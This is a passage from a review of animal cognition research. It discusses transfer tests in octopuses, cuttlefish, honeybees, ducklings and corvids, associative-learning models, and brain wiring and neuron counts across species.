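The researchers then put the octopus in a small chamber facing a mirror and projected an image of a crab onto the wall behind it, to the left or right. To earn a real crab, the octopus had to turn away from the reflection and go to the correct side of the back wall. The animals averaged 73% correct in the 30 trials in which they chose a side without touching the mirror, and 69% when the researchers included trials with mirror contact. In 59% of their correct trials, the octopuses climbed over the chamber's side wall,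 towards a place they couldn't yet see.

All three octopuses chose correctly on their first trial with the new arrangement, but three animals guessing between two sides would all be right one time in eight. They could also have chosen correctly by just moving to the side where they saw the image, because a crab behind an octopus and to its left appears on the left of the mirror. That rule doesn't explain why they went backwards, but their earlier training had rewarded them for not approaching reflections. Kieseler and colleagues think the octopuses probably related the reflection to the layout of the tank, though they say their experiment can't rule out simpler associative learning.

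### Memory and choice in cuttlefish

Much of the work on cuttlefish concerns memory and self-control. Ponte, Chiandetti and colleagues (2022), in *Cephalopod Behavior*, review experiments in which cuttlefish remembered what they had eaten, where, and how long ago. In a test of source memory, which is memory of how one learned something, cuttlefish could recall after a long delay whether they had seen something or smelled it. They can also wait for a reward. These abilities make flexible behaviour easier, since an animal that can hold back an immediate response has time to use what it knows. They are not themselves evidence that cuttlefish apply a learned rule to new kinds of items.

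Pei, Lai and Chiao (2026), in *Cuttlefish use the negation of dead prey to judge food value*, tested untrained choices by offering young cuttlefish one live shrimp on one side and a live shrimp with one or more dead ones on the other. The animals never got to eat the shrimp they chose, so rewards could not teach them an answer. They chose the lone live shrimp 58% of the time when the other side had one dead shrimp, and 80% when it had four. Pei and colleagues suggest that cuttlefish may subtract the dead prey from the live, but allow that the animals might simply respond to the number of dead shrimp. The second explanation is enough to account for the results, because a dislike of motionless prey would produce the same choices without anything like logical negation.

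### Learning by watching

The most famous claim about octopus learning is that octopuses can learn by watching each other. It comes from a 1992 experiment by Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto, who trained some octopuses to attack a red ball and others to attack a white one, rewarding correct choices with fish and punishing errors with shocks. Untrained octopuses that watched these demonstrators then tended to attack the same ball. This was surprising because octopuses live mostly alone and have little opportunity to learn from others.

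Critics soon proposed a simpler mechanism called stimulus enhancement. An octopus that sees another attack a ball might pay more attention to that ball and choose it too, without learning that attacking it brings food.

Preferences complicate these results too. Boal notes that octopuses with no training chose the red ball 53% of the time on the first day of testing and 78% on the fifth. An observer that had watched a red-ball demonstrator might therefore have chosen red anyway. The observers that saw the white ball attacked provide more useful evidence because they had to go against this preference, but stimulus enhancement could also explain their choices. Another group repeated the experiment with consistent results but published only an abstract. Even if octopuses learn by watching, the observers in this experiment chose between the same two kinds of ball they had seen demonstrated, so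 their choices are weak evidence of how they would handle new objects.

### The missing transfer tests

No one seems to have published an octopus version of the two-item same/different test, or of the relational matching test that crows and amazon parrots passed. One octopus in the 2017 reversal experiment had earlier training in a concept-formation study, but Bublitz and colleagues list those data as unpublished.

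Experimental tasks can be much simpler than the abstract thought their papers' titles suggest. In *Tropical Octopus Can Learn to Recognize Real and Virtual Symbolic Objects*, Kawashima, Takei and colleagues trained octopuses to respond to a white ball, and the animals then chose it over an object they had not been trained on. An octopus can do this by recognizing the ball, without learning any relation between objects. Transfer between senses, such as recognizing by touch an object it had only seen, would be more impressive. But most studies of octopus senses have looked at one sense at a time, as Kawashima and Ikeda (2025) point out in *Cross-Modal Object Recognition and Reliability Between Visual and Tactile Senses in Octopus*.

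Two older experiments that Boal reviews come closer to what is needed. In 1963, Sutherland and colleagues trained octopuses to tell a square from a slightly slanted parallelogram. After 170 trials, the animals were right only 54% of the time. But in unrewarded trials with a more slanted parallelogram, their choices showed that they had learned something about the difference. This is transfer, but only to an exaggerated version of the training shape.

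The other experiment, from 1964, gave 16 octopuses two pairs of shapes, one after the other. They took an average of six days to learn the first pair. Half then had 100 extra trials on it. The octopuses without extra practice took six days to learn the second pair, and those with extra practice took eight. So there was no sign that learning one problem helped with the next, although the second pair may have been harder. A useful follow-up would give octopuses a new pair of shapes after many reversals. If they had learned a general strategy of switching after an error, they should reverse the new pair quickly too.

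Copying the bird experiments directly would be difficult, partly because octopuses don't live long. Monkeys and pigeons took 3,000 or more trials on their first eight pictures. At 20 trials a day, an octopus would need at least 150 days to complete that many, which is about as long as each octopus's entire training lasted in the 2017 reversal experiment. The most successful octopus in that experiment completed about 1,500 trials before it stopped cooperating. Late in training, researchers also can't easily tell a failure to learn from the effects of age.

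Motivation is another difficulty. Octopuses eat many kinds of prey, and Bublitz and colleagues suggest that food may influence their decisions less than danger does. A low score on a test with food rewards could therefore underestimate what they can learn. Octopuses are also solitary, which makes some tests unsuitable, such as the parts of the ape test battery that require an animal to read an experimenter's intentions.

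*Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* goes further, arguing that researchers cannot measure an animal's cognitive ability separately from its body and senses. This is a good reason not to rank octopuses against crows on a single scale of intelligence. But researchers can still test generalization, because a transfer test measures whether an animal gets new cases right, whatever process it uses.

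Tests of transfer could be short and still suit the animal. Kieseler and colleagues propose testing more octopuses with new mirror arrangements. If researchers scored only the first trial of each arrangement, they could measure transfer without thousands of training trials.

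## Insects, ducklings and simple models that pass similar tests

Honeybees can pass a same/different transfer test with a brain of about one cubic millimetre and fewer than a million neurons. They have no pallium, so passing this kind of test does not require any part of the vertebrate forebrain. It is also unclear what the test measures, because a small artificial network can behave in much the same way just by detecting whether something is new.

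### Honeybees in a maze

Martin Giurfa and colleagues published the main experiment in 2001, and *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* (Giurfa, 2021) reviews it along with later work. A free-flying bee passed a sample, such as a blue disc, at the entrance to a Y-shaped maze and then chose between an arm marked with blue and an arm marked with yellow. The arm that matched the sample held sugar water. The sample and the position of the correct arm varied between visits, so a bee could not succeed by favouring one colour or one side.

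One group of bees trained for 60 trials with blue and yellow, and another with vertical and horizontal gratings. The researchers then gave each group the other group's stimuli without reward, and both groups chose the arm that matched the sample. Some bees transferred the rule from smells to colours. Others learned the opposite rule, to choose the stimulus that differed from the sample. Bees averaged about 75% correct on both familiar and new stimuli, against 50% by chance. Switching from smells to colours is a bigger change than switching between sets of pictures, so in this respect the bees showed more robust generalization than most of the bird experiments tested.

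Critics suggested that the bees were only showing flower constancy, their habit of returning to the same kind of flower. Giurfa replies that bees stay with a flower because it has fed them, while the sample in the maze gave no food. Flower constancy also can't explain how bees learned to choose the stimulus that differed. The bees were experienced foragers with unknown histories, however, and that problem is harder to dismiss. *Spontaneous relational and object similarity in wild bumblebees* raises the further problem that animals can pass matching tests by responding to how much the stimuli vary.

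### How a small network tells new from familiar

Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues (2018), in *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network*, modelled the mushroom bodies, which are the parts of the insect brain that combine information from several senses. Cells there called Kenyon cells respond up to 50% less to a stimulus when a bee meets it again within a few minutes. The model uses this weakening as its memory of the sample:

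1. The simulated bee sees blue at the entrance. The cells that responded to blue then become less responsive, and their output drops to 70% of its earlier level.
2. Inside the maze, the bee faces one arm at a time. Blue now produces a weak total response, while yellow produces a full one.
3. A few inhibitory neurons add up the responses and fire only if the total passes a threshold. Yellow activates them and blue does not.
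4. When these neurons fire, they inhibit the decision to enter the arm. Experience determines how strongly they do so.

If the bee enters an arm while the inhibitory neurons are active, the strength of the inhibition changes by −0.03 × (*R* − 2/3), where *R* is 1 if the bee finds food and 0 if it doesn't. Entering an arm with a new stimulus and finding nothing raises the inhibition by 0.02, while finding food lowers it by 0.01. The bee therefore learns from its mistakes to avoid new stimuli when matching earns food, and learns from its successes to approach them when choosing the different stimulus earns food.

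The rule transfers because the inhibitory neurons receive only the total response, with no information about which stimulus produced it. After training with colours, a vertical grating at the entrance weakens the response to vertical gratings and leaves the response to horizontal ones strong, and the same connections produce the right choice. When Cope and colleagues froze learning in these connections, transfer disappeared, even though the network could still learn about particular stimuli.

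The model's learning curves resemble those of real bees, but this doesn't prove that bees use the same mechanism. Cope and colleagues tuned the threshold to make the model work, and the role they give the inhibitory neurons is a hypothesis. An earlier model that Arena and colleagues built for robots also transfers the rule, so transfer scores alone could not distinguish the two models. But the earlier model learns in 3 trials instead of 60, and its Kenyon cells respond more strongly to repeated stimuli, which is the opposite of what happens in insects.

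The model should stop transferring the rule when the delay between sample and choice is too long. Bees have this limitation too, since they remember the sample for only about five seconds, whereas capuchin monkeys can apply the rule whatever the delay. But the weakening in real Kenyon cells lasts for minutes, so it can't by itself explain why bees forget so soon.

In another experiment that Giurfa reviews, bees learned to match displays with two or three items, and then matched new displays by number even though the colours, shapes and arrangements had changed. The model does not obviously explain this, because it would treat a display with new colours and shapes as a new stimulus unless its inputs already encoded number.

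The relational matching test that hooded crows and amazon parrots passed would be harder still, because the correct card shares no items with the sample. Even if the network could detect when a card showed two identical items, always choosing that card would be correct only when the sample also showed two identical items.

### Ducklings that follow "same" or "different"

In imprinting, ducklings learn to follow a moving object they see soon after hatching, normally their mother. Martinho and Kacelnik (2016), in *Ducklings imprint on the relational concept of "same or different"*, tested whether ducklings could imprint on the relation between two objects. As Wright and Kelly describe the procedure, each duckling saw a pair of objects circling an arena for 25 minutes, spent 30 minutes in the dark, and then had 10 minutes to follow either of two new pairs. For example, a duckling that had seen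 two identical spheres might have to choose between a pair of pyramids and a pair consisting of a cube and a cuboid. The ducklings received no rewards.

Life Lines' *Study suggests ducklings understand same vs different* reports that 32 of the 47 ducklings scored on shape preferred the pair with the familiar relation, as did 45 of the 66 scored on colour, or 68% overall. Live Science's *These Ducks Aren't Lame* gives the number tested as 152, so these totals leave out about a quarter of the ducklings.

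If ducklings had no preference, a result this lopsided would turn up less than once in a thousand experiments. But a duckling that approached one pair slightly more often counted the same as one that followed it the whole time. Hupé (2017), in *Comment on "Ducklings imprint on the relational concept of 'same or different'"*, argued that a more robust analysis called the conclusions into question. Jan Langbein and Birger Puppe, quoted in Gizmodo, thought many of the ducklings had approached the objects at random. Martinho stood by the result. A weak preference across the group is compatible with random behaviour in many of its members, so the two sides may disagree more about how much the ducklings learned than about whether they learned anything.

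The ducklings might also have used a simpler cue. Two different objects look more varied than two identical ones, and pigeons seem to use variety with large arrays of pictures. Martinho-Truswell, McGregor and Kacelnik (2019), in *Ducklings imprint on chromatic heterogeneity*, showed a series of multicoloured cubes to 12 ducklings, a series of single-coloured cubes to another 12, and no cubes to a third group of 12. In the first test, 10 of the 12 ducklings that had seen multicoloured cubes preferred a new multicoloured one. This preference had disappeared by the fifth test, probably because the ducklings were also imprinting on the test cubes. The ducklings that had seen single-coloured cubes behaved much like those that had seen none.

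So variety can guide imprinting, but it may not fully explain the 2016 result. The University of Oxford's *Bird-brained?* (2016) reports that the ducklings in that study learned "same" as well as "different", whereas the ducklings in the later study showed a clear effect only for variety. *Imprinting on time-structured acoustic stimuli in ducklings*, a follow-up with sounds, found only a weak and inconclusive preference for a familiar gap between new sounds.

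Even if the original finding holds, it concerns only which object a duckling follows in its first days. Wright and Kelly suggest testing whether imprinted ducks later find it easier to learn an ordinary same/different task. That would show whether they can use the relation for anything else.

### Planning by learned value

Ravens that save a tool or token for the next day seem to be thinking ahead. In *What can associative learning do for planning?*, Lind (2018) simulated the raven experiment with a model that cannot imagine future events. He also simulated a 2006 experiment by Mulcahy and Call in which orangutans and bonobos saved tools for later.

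The model stores two kinds of value. One, *v*, is the value of doing something in response to a stimulus, such as picking up a token. The other, *w*, is the value that the stimulus itself has acquired. After each action, both move towards the value of whatever comes next:

Δ*v* = α(*u*′ + *w*′ − *v*)

Δ*w* = α(*u*′ + *w*′ − *w*)

Here *u*′ is the inborn value of the next stimulus, *w*′ is its learned value, and α is the learning rate, which Lind set at 0.2.

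Suppose a raven picks up a token, meets a human, hands over the token and gets food worth 6. If learned values start at zero, and we ignore the small penalty for acting, the first exchange raises the value of the human to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The token gains nothing yet, because the human had no learned value when the raven picked up the token. On the second exchange, the token gains 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. With practice, value keeps passing back until the token is worth nearly as much as the food.

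The probability of each action is proportional to e^*v*, where *v* is the action's learned value. Once taking the token is worth nearly 6, a simulated raven will choose it over an immediate treat worth 2 by odds of about e⁴, or 55 to 1, which looks like self-control. A night's delay makes little difference, because learned values last a long time.

As in the real experiments, the simulated animals usually chose the useful objects, and the ravens scored higher than the apes, although Lind used the same learning rule for both. The ravens had more practice, including 35 trials with the token, and had already handled the useless objects without getting any food. When Lind removed *w* from the model, the simulated animals could no longer learn to save objects for later.

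The model fits one of the ape experiments poorly. Mulcahy and Call tried to rule out conditioning by rewarding two new apes for bringing back the right tool, without letting them use it. The apes brought it only 2 times out of 16, less often than the model predicted. Mulcahy and Call took the contrast with the earlier experiments as evidence of planning. Lind answers that the connection between tool and reward was less clear in this experiment. That explanation is plausible, but the simulation did not include it.

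The model also doesn't cover experiments in which jays hide food for later. Its fit to other experiments depends partly on guesses, such as how many times the ravens had handled the useless objects. Lind appropriately concludes only that associative learning (learning which stimuli and actions lead to reward) cannot be ruled out. *Great apes can defer exchange* reports that chimpanzees and orangutans saved objects to trade, but it also acknowledges that the apes may have picked the right object just because it had so often brought them food.

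The model's main limitation for generalization is that it attaches values to particular stimuli. A tool that looked unlike any earlier one would have no learned value, however well suited it was to the job. An animal that reliably chose such a tool on the first trial would be doing something the model can't.

### Macphail's hypothesis

In the 1980s, the psychologist Euan Macphail proposed that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence. He accepted that they score differently on tests, but wanted researchers to rule out differences in motivation, perception and other conditions before inferring a difference in intelligence. Lind's simulation fits this hypothesis well, since differences in training were enough to make ravens look better than apes. The finding that pigeons need fewer pictures to learn the same/different rule if they start with a larger set also fits it well.

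The corvids' early success on that task is harder to explain away. Clark's nutcrackers showed some transfer after training on only eight pictures, while pigeons showed none, even though the pigeons could evidently see the pictures and wanted the food. A defender of Macphail could still attribute the difference to the nutcrackers' earlier life in the wild. But if any difference in circumstances is accepted as an explanation for a difference in scores, Macphail's hypothesis becomes almost impossible to refute.

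Macphail also claimed that associative learning explains all intelligent behaviour in these animals. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* cites experiments against this claim, in which inexperienced chicks can get around a barrier by first moving away from the object they want. The chicks had no opportunity to learn this by reward, so the experiments are good evidence against the claim about associative learning, but they don't show that one species is more intelligent than another.

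### From behaviour to mechanism

When a simple and a complex mechanism both fit the results, psychologists often choose the simple one. They cite Morgan's Canon, C. Lloyd Morgan's 1894 rule against crediting an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain its behaviour. Mikhalevich, Powell and Logan (2017), in *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?*, reject a general preference for simple mechanisms. They point out that a simple explanation can refer to a complicated mechanism, and that evolution often produces such mechanisms.

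They also consider an evolutionary argument for the preference, which is that natural selection should favour simple mechanisms because brain tissue uses so much energy. This follows only if the simple mechanism does everything the complex one does, but a mechanism that explains an animal's success in one experiment may be of little use in the rest of its life.

Mikhalevich and colleagues propose that flexible behaviour is better evidence of complex cognition when the animal also lives in a varied environment that rewards using many kinds of information and has a brain with enlarged or specialized regions for combining it. They find this combination in several distantly related lineages. Octopuses and cuttlefish, for example, hunt mobile prey, learn well and have vertical lobes, while their relative the nautilus scavenges, has poor long-term memory and lacks vertical lobes. Some of their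 other examples are weaker. For instance, they describe honeybees as unable to reverse a learned preference, but Cope and colleagues fitted their model to data from honeybees that did.

Mikhalevich and colleagues defend their proposal against a charge of circularity by arguing that the three features occur together because similar environments select for them. But the proposal becomes circular if we use it to find out which architectures support flexible intelligence. If an animal's brain structure is part of the evidence that it has complex cognition, we can't use that animal as independent evidence that complex cognition needs such a structure.

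Breadth of transfer avoids this circle because researchers can measure it without looking at the brain. It also separates general abilities from narrow ones better than any single test. Cope's model handles same/different problems and some simpler kinds of learning, and Lind's handles saving tools. Someone could combine the two and add a mechanism for each new test an animal passes, but the result would give no reason to expect success on the next unfamiliar task, whereas a general ability would. So each further kind of problem that an animal solves on its first attempts makes the piecemeal explanation less plausible.

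By this standard, honeybees deserve more credit than their brain size might suggest, since they have transferred rules across colours, patterns, smells and numbers. The ducklings have shown transfer only in what they follow. Crows have succeeded on a wider range of problems, but much of the evidence comes from different species and a few birds at a time. Hooded crows matched relations, carrion crows found the odd shape, and ravens saved tools, but these results don't show that any one crow could do all three. Each raven that took the ape test battery did face a range of problems, though with feedback.

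## How the brains are wired

Transfer scores are often not enough to tell one mechanism from another. Anatomy narrows the possibilities, because a cell can combine only the signals that reach it. Anatomy also shows which structures each flexible animal lacks.

### Six layers, or five

Anatomists number the layers of the neocortex from I at the surface to VI at the bottom. In the textbook account, signals from the senses pass through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and arrive mainly in layer IV. Cells there send them up to layers II and III, which pass them to other cortical areas and down to layers V and VI. The two deepest layers send output to the rest of the brain. Much the same circuit repeats in columns across the neocortex. Long horizontal fibres join the columns, so cells that respond to an object's colour can become associated with cells that respond to its shape.

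Whales and dolphins don't fit this account. In *Cetaceans Have Complex Brains for Complex Cognition* (2007), Marino, Connor and colleagues describe a thin neocortex with no visible layer IV and a thick layer I that holds far more cells than it does in land mammals. They suggest that fibres from the thalamus may be wired very differently, but they infer this from how the layers look, not from tracing the fibres.

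Dolphins nevertheless show behaviour close to robust generalization. Researchers taught bottlenose dolphins a signal meaning "copy what the other dolphin just did", and the dolphins copied actions that were new to them. The dolphins then extended the rule to humans, at the poolside and on a television screen, and one used its tail to stand in for a person's leg. Marino and colleagues were writing to rebut Paul Manger's claim that whale brains grew large to generate heat and that whales show no complex cognition, but the imitation results don't depend on why the brains grew. If the results hold, a mammal can behave flexibly without a distinct layer IV, though it presumably still needs somewhere else for thalamic signals to arrive.

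### Columns and clusters in birds

The evidence for layers and columns in the sensory part of the bird pallium comes mainly from Stacho and colleagues (2020), whose work Güntürkün and colleagues summarize. Stacho's team mapped fibres with polarized light, traced individual pathways, and found the same column-shaped circuit for every sense. The circuit was nearly identical in pigeons and barn owls, which are only distantly related.

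This circuit resembles the mammalian one but differs in two known ways. In mammals, layer IV receives little feedback from the other layers, but the matching layer in birds receives a great deal, so incoming signals in birds mix immediately with the results of later processing. Nobody yet knows how much this changes what the circuit computes. Columns in the dorsal ventricular ridge, the lower part of the bird pallium, also lack the output layers that mammalian columns have (V and VI) and instead send their signals out through a separate cluster of cells called the arcopallium.

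The NCL also lies in this ridge, and neither it nor the motor areas have layers or columns. Researchers don't know how the cells inside the NCL connect to each other, so the lack of layers doesn't show that crows think with a completely different circuit from apes. If someone scattered the cells of a cortical column into a clump but kept every connection, the clump might compute much the same thing, because a circuit depends on which cells connect rather than where they sit. So crows may still need a cortex-like pattern of connections among their associative cells.

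### The pigeon's wiring diagram

Researchers know much more about the connections between regions of the bird brain. *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain* (Shanahan, Bingman and colleagues, 2013) combined four decades of tracing studies into a diagram of the pigeon forebrain with 52 regions and 344 one-way connections, about 13% of the 2,652 possible. The diagram shows whether a connection exists but not how strong it is, and it counts unreported connections as absent.

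They tested whether the pigeon has a small-world network, which combines tightly knit neighbourhoods with short routes between them. One measure was clustering, or how often two regions that both connect to a third also connect to each other. The pigeon scored 0.365, compared with 0.251 for random networks whose regions had the same numbers of incoming and outgoing connections. The other measure was the average number of steps between regions, which was 2.40 in the pigeon and 2.31 in the random networks. The small-world index divides the first ratio by the second:

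(0.365 / 0.251) / (2.40 / 2.31) ≈ 1.40

This puts the pigeon between the cat, at 1.30, and the macaque, at 1.71. But the pigeon's index was an insignificant 1.04 when the comparison was with random networks that matched only the total numbers of regions and connections, because routes in those networks averaged 1.76 steps.

Five regions are hubs because they lie on unusually many of the shortest routes: the NCL, two premotor regions in the arcopallium, a region beside the hippocampus, and one whose connections resemble those of the mammalian cingulate cortex. Mammals have hubs in similar places. Shanahan and colleagues think that birds and mammals probably inherited the hippocampal hub from their common ancestor, while the NCL and the premotor hubs probably evolved convergently.

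They also divided the network into five modules, groups of regions that connect more densely with each other than with the rest, and found human counterparts for all but the auditory module. Their algorithm had returned only two large modules. They adjusted the division by hand, which raised its modularity score from 0.280 to 0.302 and made better anatomical sense to them. The resemblance to human modules therefore depends partly on the researchers' judgement.

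Hubs and modules are unlikely to explain why some animals generalize better than others because, as Güntürkün and colleagues warn, many less capable species also have them. Small-world structure is not limited to clever animals either. In 1998 Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz found it in a roundworm with about 300 neurons and in the power grid of the western United States. A wiring diagram of a crow's brain would be a better test, but the review *Connectomes* lists only one such diagram for any bird, the pigeon.

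Birds seem to lack one connection that mammals have, a direct link between the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex that helps make memories last and retrieve them in the right context. The pigeon diagram shows no direct link between the hippocampal regions and the NCL, but it does show two-step routes in both directions, for instance through a region called the hyperpallium laterale. Food-hiding birds have excellent memories, so the direct link can't be necessary for good memory in general. Nobody has shown whether the indirect routes do what the direct link does in mammals.

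### Fan-out and fan-in in the octopus

Anatomists studying the octopus brain have concentrated on the vertical lobe. Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues (2023), in *Connectomics of the Octopus vulgaris vertical lobe*, cut a piece of one animal's lobe into 892 slices, each 30 nanometres thick, and traced 516 cells and fibres through them. The piece was less than a ten-thousandth of the lobe, so their totals for the whole lobe depend on the rest being similar. A second small sample from the same animal had the same patterns of connection.

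About 1.8 million fibres carry information, much of it visual, into a lobe of about 25 million cells. Simple cells make up 89.3% of these cells, and each receives input from just one fibre, so each fibre supplies about 12 simple cells (fan-out). The simple cells then converge on large output cells at a ratio of about 400 to one (fan-in).

A miniature version shows how such a circuit can learn. Suppose four fibres signal red, white, round and square. Each contacts two simple cells, making eight in total. Four output cells, one for each combination of colour and shape, collect from two simple cells each. Every active simple cell sends a signal of 1, and an output cell fires if its total reaches 4.

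A red ball gives the red-and-round output cell a total of 2, too little to make it fire, so the octopus attacks the ball. The octopus gets an electric shock, and the synapses (the junctions between cells) that carried "red" and "round" double in strength. The next time a red ball appears, the output cell receives 2 + 2 = 4 and fires. In the real lobe the output cells probably inhibit attack, so the octopus now holds back. A white ball gives the white-and-round cell only 1 + 2 = 3, so the octopus still attacks it.

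With a threshold of 3, the white ball and a red cube would also stop the attack, but a white cube, at 2, would not. The threshold is part of this circuit's inductive bias because it determines how far learning from one shock generalizes to objects that share some features with the first.

Sharing features is not enough for the same/different task, though. Suppose an output cell responds to two items, each red or white. It adds *a* if the left item is red or *b* if it is white, and *c* if the right item is red or *d* if it is white. The two matching pairs score *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*, and the two non-matching pairs score *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*. Both sets have the same total, so if both matching pairs pass the threshold, at least one non-matching pair must pass it too, whatever the strengths of the synapses. A later cell could combine the outputs for red-red and white-white, but it would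 detect only those two pairs and would not recognize blue-blue as a match. If octopuses can learn "same" as a general rule, they need something beyond this simple chain.

The lobe also contains complex cells, which Bidel and colleagues discovered. They make up only 1.6% of the total, but each combines dozens to hundreds of inputs from the fibres and the simple cells. They probably inhibit the output cells, since some of their branches seem to contain an inhibitory chemical messenger, and recordings show inhibition in some output cells. This inhibition could make recognition more robust to changes in lighting. In the miniature circuit, brighter light that doubled every signal would raise the signal for a harmless white cube from 2 to 4 and wrongly stop the attack. Complex cells that tracked the overall level of activity could subtract the excess.

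A follow-up preprint, *Cellular and synaptic organization of the Octopus vertical lobe* (Bidel, Meirovitch and colleagues, 2025), sorts complex cells into five types by shape. One bushy type gets 79% of its inputs from the fibres and 19% from simple cells, while a very narrow type gets 27% and 63%. The first type may therefore track mostly the raw input, and the second mostly the signal after learning has changed it.

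Signals in the sampled circuit run almost entirely forward, with fewer loops than chance would produce, whereas the bird's sensory columns have heavy feedback. This finding covers only fast signals inside one lobe. Bidel and colleagues suspect that another set of fibres brings feedback from the region that receives the lobe's output, so the octopus brain as a whole may still depend on loops.

### Where the synapses strengthen

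In the octopus, as in the miniature circuit, the synapses between the incoming fibres and the simple cells are the ones that strengthen with use. The cuttlefish vertical lobe has the same basic plan, but *Alternative sites of synaptic plasticity* (2011) reports that the strengthening happens one step later, between the simple cells and the output cells.

The two arrangements can do the same computation. A simple cell's output is proportional to its input, so the signal that reaches an output cell is the input multiplied by the strengths of the first and second synapses. Doubling either strength has the same effect. Evolution therefore changed the mechanism of learning between fairly close relatives while leaving the same result possible. Even a seemingly basic feature of a learning circuit, the site of strengthening, would be a poor guide to how the animal generalizes.

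Shomrat, Zarrella and colleagues (2008), in *The Octopus Vertical Lobe Modulates Short-Term Learning Rate*, tested whether this strengthening matters for behaviour. They taught octopuses to attack a white ball for food, then shocked them whenever they touched a red one. An octopus passed when it left the red ball alone on four trials in a row. Octopuses with an intact lobe needed 4.9 trials on average. Those with most of the fibres into the lobe cut needed 10.2, and they remembered the lesson poorly the next day. But all 12 octopuses with cut fibres still attacked the white ball, so the older memory had survived.

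In other octopuses, the researchers used electrical stimulation to strengthen synapses throughout the lobe before training. These animals stopped touching the red ball slightly sooner than the comparison group, but they too remembered the training poorly the next day. The miniature circuit suggests their memory was poor because a shock can't single out "red" and "round" when the synapses for every feature are already strong. Lasting memory seems to need strengthening of particular synapses rather than a general increase.

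### Octopuses without a vertical lobe

Octopuses that have lost the vertical lobe behave normally in an aquarium but learn slowly and keep making mistakes when trained, as Wells and Wells found in *The Influence of Preoperational Training on the Performance of Octopuses*. How badly they do depends heavily on the test.

*Simultaneous Shape Discrimination in Octopus After Removal of the Vertical Lobe* (Muntz, Sutherland and Young, 1962) reports on octopuses trained to attack a black square and not a white one. When both squares were in view, animals that had lost most of the vertical lobe chose correctly 75% of the time, compared with 92% for intact animals. When the squares appeared one at a time, the operated animals scored 53%, about chance, even though they had already learned the same pair. Intact animals with no earlier practice passed 80% by the second day.

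Muntz and colleagues explained the result by the tendency of octopuses without the lobe to attack anything after a meal and nothing after a shock. These swings greatly lower their scores when they see one shape and must decide whether to attack it. The swings matter less when two shapes are present, because the animal can still attack whichever it prefers. So other parts of the brain can store some knowledge of the difference between the squares, and the lobe helps the animal act on it consistently.

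Learning by touch depends on other lobes. *Lateral Interaction and Transfer in the Tactile Memory of the Octopus* (Wells and Young, 1966) reports that blinded octopuses can learn to tell rough objects from smooth ones even after losing most of the upper brain, including every part known to take part in visual learning, as long as three particular lobes remain. Octopuses can therefore learn some things without the vertical lobe. The experiments with balls and squares can't show whether octopuses need it to generalize, because they measured how well the animals learned and remembered the training objects.

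### The same plan in insects and the cerebellum

Fan-out followed by fan-in also occurs in the mushroom bodies of insects and in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the vertebrate brain that helps coordinate movement. In a fruit fly, about 50 channels carrying smell information spread out to 2,000 Kenyon cells. Each Kenyon cell combines about six inputs, so it can respond to a particular mixture of smells.

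A simple cell in the octopus has only one input and can't do this. Bidel and colleagues propose that a bundle of several hundred simple cells and a few complex ones functions like a single Kenyon cell. They found bundles of this kind, and one short stretch of an output cell's branches received signals from 160 simple cells and six complex ones, all from two bundles. They studied preserved tissue rather than active cells, so it is still a guess that each bundle works as a unit.

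The review *The vertical lobe of cephalopods* (2015) attributes the shared plan to convergent evolution and notes that the cells, chemical messengers and mechanisms that strengthen connections vary widely. But the convergence may not be complete. *Cell type diversity in a developing octopus brain* finds that vertical lobe cells resemble a type of Kenyon cell in the genes they express, and it cites a suggestion that such structures have a common origin.

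### What flexible animals can do without

The strongest evidence that flexible intelligence doesn't require a particular brain structure comes from crows, but it applies only to layers in associative areas. Dolphins provide reasonable evidence that cortical layer IV isn't required. The octopus brain differs from a mammal's far more than a crow's does, but octopuses have been given so few transfer tests that honeybees remain the better evidence that transfer is possible without a vertebrate forebrain.

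The octopus may also lack a motor map of its body, which engineers might think indispensable for controlling eight flexible arms. Mammals have such a map in their motor cortex, where neighbouring patches of cells control neighbouring muscles. Shigeno and colleagues report that electrical stimulation of the octopus's higher motor centres has failed to reveal a map, although the lower centres may have one.

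Mammals and birds both have layered sensory areas, and the surface of the octopus's optic lobe closely resembles the deep layers of a fish's retina. Güntürkün and colleagues suggest that layers may be the best design for maps of what the eye, ear and skin detect. That would explain why layers keep appearing in sensory areas, including those of pigeons, but it wouldn't mean that layers produce flexible intelligence.

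Fan-out and fan-in with adjustable synapses is the most widespread wiring plan, but it can't be sufficient for flexible intelligence, since fruit flies and pigeons have it too. Animals may have evolved it repeatedly for ordinary associative learning. The most useful missing evidence is a cell-by-cell map of the NCL in both a crow and a pigeon. If the crow's NCL shared a pattern of connections with the primate prefrontal cortex that the pigeon's lacked, that pattern would be a much better candidate explanation than any feature of the layout of the layers.

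## Neuron counts and comparisons across many species

The brains of flexible animals are laid out so differently that neuron count may matter more than layout. A modest version of this claim is that extra neurons help when the layout stays the same, and birds provide fairly good evidence for it. A bolder version is that neuron count determines flexibility whatever the layout, so a crow and an ape with equal counts should perform equally well. Ravens are a challenge to this version because they roughly match chimpanzees on most of the ape test battery with about a sixth of the pallial neurons.

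### How to count neurons

Researchers used to estimate neuron numbers by counting cells in thin slices of tissue. For a whole brain this took a huge amount of time and invited human error, as Scientific American's *Bird Brains Have as Many Neurons as Some Primates* explains. Many now use the isotropic fractionator, a method that turns the tissue into a uniform soup. Ströckens, Neves and colleagues (2022), in *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species*, applied it to six kinds of bird:

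1. They cut out a brain region, weighed it and ground it up in a detergent solution, which left the cell nuclei floating free.
2. They stained the DNA and counted the glowing nuclei in at least four small samples. Each cell has one nucleus, so scaling up the average gave the number of cells in the region. They left out red blood cells, which have nuclei in birds but not in mammals.
3. They added an antibody that attaches to a protein in the nuclei of neurons, then checked 500 nuclei to find what proportion were neurons.

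In rooks, a brain region called the nidopallium had about 303 million cells per hemisphere, of which about 71%, or 214 million, were neurons. The counting method can't show how the neurons connect, because it grinds up the tissue and destroys every connection.

### Dense brains and cheap neurons

*Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016) reports that parrots and songbirds (a group that includes crows) have twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. The birds also have a larger share of their neurons in the pallium. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* gives the ratio of pallial to cerebellar neurons as 1.6 in parrots, 0.98 in songbirds and 0.26 in mammals.

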